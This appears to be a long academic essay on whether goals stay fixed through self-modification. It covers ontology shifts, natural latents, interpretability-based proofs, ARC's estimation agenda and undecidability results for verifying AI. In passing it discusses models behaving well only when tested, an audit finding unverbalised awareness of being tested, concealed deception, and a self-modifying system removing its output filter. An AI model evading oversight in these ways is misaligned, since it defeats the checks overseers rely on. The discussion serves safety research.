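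Errors in the model also become errors in the utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. The agent should therefore keep improving its model and recomputing *u*. But a revised *u* may lead to outcomes that score badly under the current *u*, which gives the agent a reason to delete the code that revises it. Hibbard had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function, but this agent is designed to do so.

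### Translating a goal into a new model

The basic things and states in a model make up its ontology. A change in the ontology, called an ontology shift, can make a goal stated in the old terms meaningless. De Blanc considered an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that does not mention atoms, it cannot evaluate any plan until it has translated the goal. He called this an ontological crisis.

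His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a model gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and for each state it gives the probability of each sensor reading. The old and new models have the same actions and sensor readings. The agent looks for a map φ that turns each state *x* of the new model into a probability distribution over the states *y* of the old one. The new utility of *x* is then the average of the old utilities:

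*U*_new(*x*) = Σ_y φ(*y* | *x*) · *U*_old(*y*)

The agent looks for φ together with a second map ψ in the opposite direction, and chooses the pair with which each model best reproduces the other's behavior. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, it can translate the present state into the old model with φ, predict the effect there, and translate the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, the result is close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and a state should give nearly the same sensor readings as its translation. De Blanc measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and used a program to search for the maps with the smallest total divergence, without using the names of the states.

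He tried the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches from random starting points, the two ends mapped to the old ends, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle square mapped to the old second and third squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The rightmost square kept its utility of 1 and the others had 0, which is the intuitive answer.

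This goal was easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would assign a value of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and 0.496 to the middle one.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and left open what to do when the sensors change. The corridor example also involves a mild shift, in which the new model divides the same space more finely. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology shifts differ in difficulty and need different methods, and treats changes of granularity as one broad category. Success in the corridor is therefore weak evidence that the method would handle a shift from atoms to quantum fields.

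### A value that nobody chose

A smaller case shows where a number like 0.496 comes from. Suppose the old model has two states: an object is diamond, which is worth 1, or it is not, which is worth 0. The new model includes neutrons and has three states. One of them is a crystal of carbon-14, whose atoms have eight neutrons instead of the usual six. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon, but it is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen. Suppose the map gives these weights:

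| State in the new model | Weight on "diamond" | Weight on "not diamond" | Translated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal of ordinary carbon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No diamond crystal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crystal of carbon-14 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0. The designers wrote down only the 1 and the 0. The 0.5 comes from the mapping, which compares how states behave and uses no information about what the designers would have wanted. The 0.5 doesn't measure uncertainty about the facts, since the agent knows exactly what the crystal is made of.

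The weight given to carbon-14 can decide what the agent does. Suppose the agent adds up the values of the crystals it makes, and it can make either one of ordinary carbon or three of carbon-14. If an ordinary crystal is worth 1 and a carbon-14 crystal 0.5, the three are worth 1.5 and the agent makes them. If a carbon-14 crystal were worth 0.3, the three would be worth 0.9 and the agent would make the ordinary diamond.

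Arbital's definition settles this case by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who knows about neutrons could write that definition. *Ontology identification* compares the question with whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, which nobody can answer just by learning more about brains. It suggests that the agent ask its programmers about such cases. The agent must then find the programmers in its new model, which raises the same problem if the old model defined them as things made of carbon atoms.

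### Why it is not enough to prove that *u* is unchanged

Suppose a verifier finds that the utility functions of a predecessor and its successor have identical text. In both, *u* counts objects of type 6 bonded to exactly four others of type 6. If the successor's new model contains no such objects, every outcome scores 0 and all actions are equally good, so the successor satisfies the aim predicate whatever it does.

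Or suppose the successor renumbers its types by the total number of protons and neutrons. Type 6 now includes lithium-6, so the unchanged text of *u* rewards lithium. To keep rewarding diamond, the text would need 12 (and the numbers of the heavier carbon isotopes) in place of 6. A verifier that required identical text would reject a successor with the corrected text and approve one whose goal rewards lithium.

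Hibbard's approach has the same difficulty. A verifier can prove that the procedure for matching a specification to a model has not changed, but the procedure's result depends on the model.

A better predicate would cover the utility function and the model together. Once the designers have accepted a map φ, the predicate could require that for every state *x* of the successor's model, the successor's utility is within ε of Σ_y φ(*y* | *x*) · *U*_old(*y*). For finite models, a computer can check this state by state. But φ is part of the specification, so any bad choice in φ widens the specification gap. Each later shift needs its own map, and small losses build up. If a state has utility 1, and at each of ten shifts the map gives its new counterpart a weight of 0.9 on the old one and 0.1 on a state with utility 0, the final counterpart has utility 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

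### Concepts that survive translation

Another approach is to state the goal in terms that any good model must be able to express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such a guarantee is possible. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Alice wants to be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses. She can be sure exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

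- *Mediation:* for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The two conditions are enough because Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Λ is part of that information. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and Λ has to be a function of his variable in either case.

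Temperature nearly meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium, either one is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, X₁ provides almost no further information about X₂. So de Blanc's agent could keep its temperature goal in a quantum model if that model makes the same predictions about the gas and fully explains the connection between the two portions.

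The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The majority result of one batch almost always matches that of the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

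If Alice is a predecessor and Bob its successor, the predecessor can have this guarantee without knowing which model the successor will adopt. This is useful for self-modification, but the guarantee has three limits. First, the theorem requires both models to make the same predictions about some part of the world, and a successor often changes its model because the new one predicts better. Second, suitable variables do not always exist. Third, the theorem proves only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find the variable in the successor's model.

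For diamond, the result probably helps with only part of the goal. Either half of a stone is enough to tell what the whole stone is made of, so "this stone is diamond" roughly meets the conditions. The number of carbon atoms, which the utility function depends on, does not meet them, because if the stone's shape is unknown, the size of one half can't be inferred from the other.

When the goal comes from people, designers also have to translate it from human concepts. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend on the hidden variables in people's own world models. An AI might show someone pictures from two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide that the pictures miss. The person may rank the worlds equally even though they strongly prefer the one without the genocide. Designers therefore cannot test a translation just by asking people to compare what they see.

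Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give conditions under which a translation from a machine's features to a person's is good enough. They assume that a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. The machine's features can then express any values the person might have if every human feature is a weighted sum of the machine's features and this translation also fits what the person believes after each observation.

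The weighted sum is a strong requirement. For example, a robot hand might have one feature for touching the left side of a ball and one for touching the right, each equal to 1 if the hand is touching that side and 0 if not. A person may care whether the hand is gripping the ball, which requires touching both sides. No weighted sum of the two features equals 1 when the hand touches both sides and 0 when it touches only one, so the machine would need a separate feature for gripping. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large neural networks to supply features rich enough for this, but they call the proposal preliminary and leave it for others to test.

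## Why understanding a system does not establish its goal property

Designers have to understand some of a system's internals to find the concept of diamond in a trained network, or to check that a successor still pursues diamond. Most arguments for such understanding are that it makes success more likely. Proving that every successor has the goal property is a stronger requirement, and people can understand every line of a program without knowing whether it has a given property.

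### Two principles about insight

Arbital's *Understandability principle* is that the more people understand of what goes on inside their AI, the more likely they are to succeed at aligning it, or making it pursue what they intended. The entry calls this obvious and so broad that it is almost a slogan. Yudkowsky proposed a narrower version, Arbital's *Effability principle*, which says that designers are more likely to succeed the more insight they have into "the deep structure of an AI's cognitive operations".

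The entry gives expected utility as an example of such insight. When an agent reaches for some cheese and finds it too high, it changes its beliefs about how to get cheese, but it still wants cheese. Someone who has never separated beliefs from preferences might think that an AI can adapt to the world only if everything in it, including its goals, is free to change. Separating the two makes it possible to ask for an AI whose probabilities change while its utility function stays fixed.

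Both principles are about likelihood, and Arbital calls the second closer to a hope than a statement. The entry allows that someone with no idea where an AI keeps its preferences might succeed, given enough monitoring, tripwires and modesty about what to attempt, but it advises against trying. The main rival, the supervisability principle, is to focus on matching the AI's behaviour to human behaviour, since people can compare the two directly.

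### A program that people understood line by line

Consider a program with four steps:

1. Start with *n* = 5041.
2. Add up all the divisors of *n*, including 1 and *n* itself. Call the sum σ(*n*).
3. If σ(*n*) is at least e^γ · *n* · log log *n*, stop.
4. Otherwise, add 1 to *n* and go back to step 2.

Here log is the natural logarithm and γ is a constant of about 0.5772, so e^γ is about 1.781. For *n* = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, which is below the threshold of about 39,878, so the program continues.

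The program runs for ever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is true. This follows from a theorem Guy Robin proved in 1984. *Ramanujan's Heirs* (2012) sets out both halves of the theorem. If the hypothesis is true, σ(*n*) is below the threshold for every *n* from 5041 onwards, and if it is false, σ(*n*) exceeds the threshold for infinitely many *n*.

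A student can follow each step of a program that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, yet for 42 years nobody could prove that the program never stops. Writing it out in finer detail did not help. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes an idealised computer with 5,372 internal states that halts under the same condition. Its designers had specified everything it would do in every state, but they still did not know whether it would halt.

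Running the program could have revealed an exception but could never have shown that there were none. The hypothesis says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line, and checking those solutions directly has the same limitation. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a project that had verified the hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, for solutions up to a height of 100 million. Its library had 240 million lines and took 240,000 processor-hours to build, but it did not settle the hypothesis for solutions at greater heights.

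A week later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof for all heights. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Together with Robin's theorem, it establishes that the four-step program never stops.

### A proof that nobody had read

The proof reverses the situation, because people now know that the program runs for ever without, for the most part, understanding why. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result one day after its release. Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day. The communities relied on four checks instead:

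- Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Confidence in such a proof depends on the checkers. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's own checker and in others. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and it was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

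People may well come to understand the argument, but that is taking longer than certifying the proof, which did not require them to understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but the draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Three days later, a group at Anthropic posted a version of the formal proof in about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked.

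Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023) describes a discussion years earlier between the complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Ryan Williams. Fortnow had asked what would happen if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People could then find the smallest possible circuit for, say, planning a salesman's route, but they "would have no clue why that circuit works". Williams answered that they could also find the shortest formal proof that the circuit does what they wanted, and that software could check this proof even if people couldn't understand it. Fortnow accepted that people might then get answers to any question about a circuit they did not understand.

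Fortnow also suggested asking AI models to explain themselves, and reported that ChatGPT had given a sensible reason for its choice of pronouns in a translation. A reader asked how anyone could know that this was the real reason. Fortnow conceded that an oversimplified account was the best one could hope for. Williams's proposal avoids this difficulty because a checker does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. But a proof of manageable length must exist, and Rice's theorem rules out any general method for answering such questions about arbitrary programs.

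### Where understanding falls short of a guarantee

Mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove about the four-step program, which is not the case for most AI systems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for a different kind of test, a "brain scan" of AI models with a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to deceive or to seek power. A doctor can use a scan without an exact definition of health, but a proof checker cannot verify that a model has no tendency to deceive until someone has defined that tendency exactly.

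People also understood all of the four-step program, whereas they have identified only some of the features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If Sonnet contains a billion, the known features would be about 3% of the total. One of the unknown features could represent a harmful aim even if none of the known ones does.

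Even an accurate account of a system may cover only typical cases. The average value of σ(*n*)/*n* is about 1.64, while the program stops near a million only if the ratio reaches 4.68. Someone who tried numbers at random would conclude that σ(*n*) never comes close to the threshold. But any exceptions would be among the rare numbers with unusually many divisors, and one such number, 10,080, comes within 2% of the threshold for its size. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network that holds on the ordinary inputs researchers have tested can fail on rare ones.

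Finally, what people know about one version may not be true of the next. If someone edits the program to start at 5040, it stops immediately, because the divisors of 5040 add up to 19,344, which exceeds the threshold of about 19,237. Inspectors could examine every successor, but if each inspection has a small chance of missing a harmful change, the risk of missing at least one grows with the number of rewrites.

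### What a good explanation is worth in a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how far its explanations can be turned into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

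Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do this. A network gives each number a weight, called attention, that grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their attention, so the largest dominates.

They next looked for proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, sequences. A shorter one uses the fact that the network is a sum of separate paths. It follows that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is right on the rest. The shortest proofs also use the account of attention and copying:

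| What the proof uses | Operations needed | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the network's outputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths and the account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. The fuller explanation made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy did not change. The guarantee fell because the explanation simplifies the networks, and a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

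Worst-case estimates can build up. Gross and colleagues simplified each of the tables of numbers that are multiplied together to produce the attention weights. Each simplification introduced a small error, but they did not know how the errors would combine. Assuming the worst combination gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspected that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not compound. This is a serious problem for large models, which have many more layers in which errors can accumulate.

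In a 2024 experiment with 102 proof methods, shorter proofs generally required more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, and lists similar work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. The proofs in the 2024 experiment were about accuracy on random sequences, which is easy to define, and none was about what a network aims at.

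### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, hopes to avoid worst-case assumptions by giving up on proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan. Researchers would record the structure a model acquires during training and use that record to estimate a quantity such as the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe. They would then train the model to lower the estimate.

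ARC wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. In one of its examples, each whole number below 2^30 (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect the scores to balance and uses the sampled scores only for those 1,000 numbers, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. This approach is useful for assessing a model that might behave well whenever someone is testing it, because good behaviour on the tests does not count as evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

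The method is only as good as the reasons it starts from. ARC's central conjecture is that for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that type. But a trained network is far from random. Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting the finished network would not help. ARC therefore thinks it is necessary to watch the training. For a self-modifying system, this would mean watching every rewrite as well, since a predecessor could produce a successor whose code nobody can analyse.

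### What behaviour reveals about aims

An observer might try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such an observer could know about what an AI will do in a different environment. It generously assumes that the AI maximises expected utility according to its own world model, that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the AI is observed, and that the observer knows the AI's utility function.

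In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make as many patients as possible recover. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | no | yes |
| 2 | unhealthy | no | yes |
| 3 | unhealthy | yes | no |
| 4 | healthy | yes | yes |
| 5 | unhealthy | no | no |

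Three types recover with B and two with A, so the AI prescribes B. Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The AI may believe that four types will then recover with B and only one with A, and so keep prescribing B. Or it may believe that four will recover with A and two with B, and so switch to A. Bellot and colleagues give a world model for each belief, and both models fit the table. Watching the AI in the original environment, for however long, would not reveal which model it has.

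Among the patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, B cures one more type of patient than A, and that type makes up a fifth of all patients. For the other three-fifths, either A or B could do better. The AI may therefore believe that B's advantage is anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Observers can be sure that the AI will choose B only if the whole range is above zero. This would happen if four-fifths of patients already had healthy blood pressure and B cured an extra 40% of all patients, since the bottom of the range would then be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

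The range of decisions an AI might make, given its past behaviour, is widest when observers know that something in the environment will change but not how. Bellot and colleagues proved that in that case past behaviour rules out no decision. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range.

All this assumes that observers know which goal the AI pursues. Suppose it instead pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the doctors' measurement at least 90% of the time when that measurement shows a healthy patient. The guaranteed lower end of the range then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If observers don't know how the two notions are related, it falls to −1, which provides no information.

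These results count against relying on supervised behaviour alone, especially for a self-improving system that moves far from its test conditions. They do not apply to an observer who can also inspect the system's internals.

### Evidence from inside large models

AI companies now examine a model's internal activity for evidence before releasing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description carried much of the information in the activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did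 not mention this. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, the auditors confirmed the findings by other methods.

This kind of evidence can refute a goal predicate more easily than it can establish one. A single confirmed case of concealed deception shows that a model isn't always honest, just as a single number would have shown that the four-step program stops. Failing to find such a case proves little unless the search covered every possibility.

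The largest programmes have also moved away from trying to cover everything. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team turned during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change gradually over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, and now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team needs tools that catch problems by reading internal activity. Another is that the team has to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems. These are good reasons for a company with models in use, but tools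 built to detect problems do not certify that there are none.

While some researchers have become less hopeful about full understanding, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, a large model would be more like the four-step program, with parts that people can read one by one. They would still need to state what to prove about the whole model, and prove it.

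### What designers need understanding for

One reply is that designers need understanding to choose the predicate and to find the proof. The evidence that they need it to choose the predicate is strong. Nobody could have written the aim predicate for the chess program without the idea of separating beliefs from preferences. Arbital argues that an advanced AI will probably end up with something like a utility function whether or not its designers write one, and that designers who didn't write one won't know where it is. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed people who understood the statement. If the experts who examined Mathlib's definition had missed an error, the checkers would have certified 17 million lines proving a different statement.

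The second half of the argument was more convincing before November 2026. Gross and colleagues could shorten their proofs only by understanding the networks better. But Claude helped find a proof that people accepted before they understood it, so finding a proof no longer always requires human understanding. A machine might likewise work out why the small errors in a network do not accumulate, and write a proof that a checker can verify but people cannot follow. No one has done this for the aims of a large model.

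Even with machines, people would still have to decide what the proof should be about. ARC's plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or states of the world, are. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC has spent very little time on this recently and describes it as the most neglected part of the agenda.

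## What no general verifier can decide, and what that leaves possible

Designers might want a verifier, a program that reads the code of any proposed successor and reports whether it has the property they have chosen to prove. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every system that has it. Computer scientists have known since 1953 that, for most properties of interest, no program can be sound and complete for arbitrary code and also finish every time. A self-modifying system could still come with a proof that it has the property. Several recent papers conclude that nobody can verify an advanced AI, or an AI that rewrites itself, but the theorems, though correct, do not rule out such a system.

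### Rice's theorem

A program may run forever on some inputs and give no output. Mathematicians therefore describe what it computes as a partial function, which may be undefined for some inputs. Let P be any set containing some, but not all, of the partial functions that programs can compute. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether the function it computes belongs to P.

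Take the property "never takes a forbidden action", meaning that no input makes the program output that action. A program that does nothing has this property, and a program that always takes the forbidden action lacks it, so the theorem applies. To see why, suppose someone had a verifier for the property. They could use it to find out whether any program M ever stops on an input *w*:

1. Write a new program N that ignores its own input and simulates M on *w*, without acting on the outside world.
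2. Make N take the forbidden action if the simulation ends.
3. Give N to the verifier.

If the verifier approves N, M runs forever on *w*, and if it rejects N, M stops. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one existed, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

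Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, and some properties of the code itself are easy to decide. As the Alignment Forum's entry *Rice's theorem* notes, anyone can check whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. An inspector can also check, character by character, whether a successor still contains the loop that the chess program uses to pick its highest estimate. But other questions about code are as hard as the halting problem. For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a particular line, because the three-step argument above also works with that line in place of the forbidden action.

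### Safe programs without a proof

Designers could instead use a fixed set of axioms and rules to look for a proof that a program is safe. Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem limits what they can find. If a proof system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has proofs that a computer can check, it can neither prove nor refute some statements in its language. Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

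A program can be safe even if a given proof system F cannot prove it. For example, a program could search through every possible proof in F and take the forbidden action only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If F is consistent, no such proof exists, so the program is safe. But proving the program safe in F would amount to proving F's own consistency in F, which is impossible if F is consistent. A stronger system can prove this program safe, but the same construction then yields a safe program that the stronger system cannot prove safe.

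In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that a verifier with a fixed proof system must either miss some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. A verifier that errs only by missing safe systems wastes opportunities, but everything it approves is safe.

### Does safety survive the next rewrite?

Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. Every program is a finite text, so each can be assigned a number. He represents self-modification as a computable map Φ that takes a program's number *x* to its successor's number Φ(*x*). He also requires that if two programs compute the same function, their successors compute the same function as each other.

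Consider the property that *x* and Φ(*x*) are either both safe or both unsafe. Because of the earlier requirement, whether *x* has this property depends only on the function that *x* computes. If some programs have it and others do not, Rice's theorem again implies that no algorithm can decide which ones do. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that, even given that a system is safe, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next rewrite. He also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and he considers such a system narrow AI, not general AI.

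The conclusion about the next rewrite does not follow from the theorem as stated. In his example, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and Φ produces successors that give no output except possibly on input 0. No successor is safe, so anyone who knows the present system is safe also knows the next one will not be. The question is undecidable here only because nobody can decide in general whether the present system is safe.

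He is right about other maps. Suppose a system only prints the text of a program M and an input *w*, and its successor runs M on *w* and takes a forbidden action if M stops. Every such system is plainly safe, but its successor is safe only if M never stops on *w*, and no algorithm can decide that for every M and *w*.

A certificate can last even if the system never stops changing. Suppose the heater program moves its threshold halfway towards 25 degrees each week, from 20 to 22.5, then to 23.75, and so on. Its behaviour changes every week, but we can prove by induction that every version keeps the heater off above 25 degrees. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem can still hold for this map, because the map may make other safe programs unsafe, but that does not affect the proof for this program.

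### Machines that always halt

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that may run forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose avoiding such programs. They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, so they suggest that designers start with a few parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties.

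A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, because each layer needs a fixed amount of computation. If its input has L bits, an inspector could in principle test all 2^L inputs. That would usually take far too long, so Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs with a judge program. The judge checks each output together with its input, and if it rejects the output, the system instead returns a harmless one that the judge accepts. The system then satisfies the judge on every input, however its designers trained the network.

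An agent that runs a network in a loop may never finish, which would leave the judge with no output to assess. Melo and colleagues therefore add a step counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state. They suggest about 32 such states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. They think halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee it.

Even for programs that always halt, a general verifier can decide safety only if the number of steps is limited in advance. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs another program, M, for *n* steps, and takes a forbidden action if M has stopped by then. It halts on every input but is safe only if M never stops, so an algorithm that could decide the safety of all such programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If a counter stops every run after T steps, the program can read at most T symbols of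 its input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite machines

*Design, implement and verify*, a LessWrong post, points out that Rice's theorem no longer applies if one considers only programs that fit in the universe. Because such a program has finite memory, an inspector could follow it until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But this could take far too long to be practical, since a machine with just 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states (about 2 × 10^90), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

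In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite checking also fails in principle, because of a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements such as "every object has a successor". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can describe a computer with limited memory running for a limited time. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure.

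The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a statement that describes a run of M from start to finish. This statement is true in some finite structure exactly when M stops, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that listed every statement true in all finite structures would therefore eventually identify every program that never stops. Running programs eventually identifies every one that does stop, so doing both at once would solve the halting problem.

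An inspector can therefore check one machine of known size, given enough time, but no algorithm can check every specification on machines of all sizes. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers all sizes, since nobody knows what configuration it will adopt next. He adds that checking even one fixed machine can take impractically long, as searching every possible game of chess would.

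This is a good objection to automatic checking as a general method, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular design. Programmers can prove by induction that a particular sorting program works on lists of every length, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. The objection does not rule out the filter either, because the judge assesses each output as it arrives without having to predict every future one.

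The filter has other weaknesses. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty, which is the specification gap again. A self-modifying system could also remove its filter. If the judge must approve each rewrite as well, it has to assess a program instead of a single output, so Rice's theorem applies. A judge that always finishes must then approve some unsafe rewrites or refuse some safe ones.

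### From all programs to one program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI would harm people. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, people can prove particular theorems, such as Pythagoras' theorem, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

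*Design, implement and verify* gives a code example of a function that returns *a* + *b*, unless some complicated program stops within *a* steps, in which case it returns *a* + *b* − 1. The function adds correctly for every input only if that program never stops. Someone who needs a calculator can avoid this question by writing a function that just adds.

For every verifier that always finishes, there is some program that it misjudges. It does not follow that every verifier misjudges the same program, still less that nobody can verify any self-modifying system. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make this kind of error in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* when they infer from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable. They propose that diverse AI agents should keep one another in check. In their experiments, agents using open models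 changed their opinions more often in debates than agents using proprietary models. These results may help in designing groups of agents, but they do not support the claim that misalignment is inevitable.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but thinks the case that matters is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The heater shows that people can verify at least one self-modifying system, but it is not a superintelligence, so it does not refute Yampolskiy's claim.

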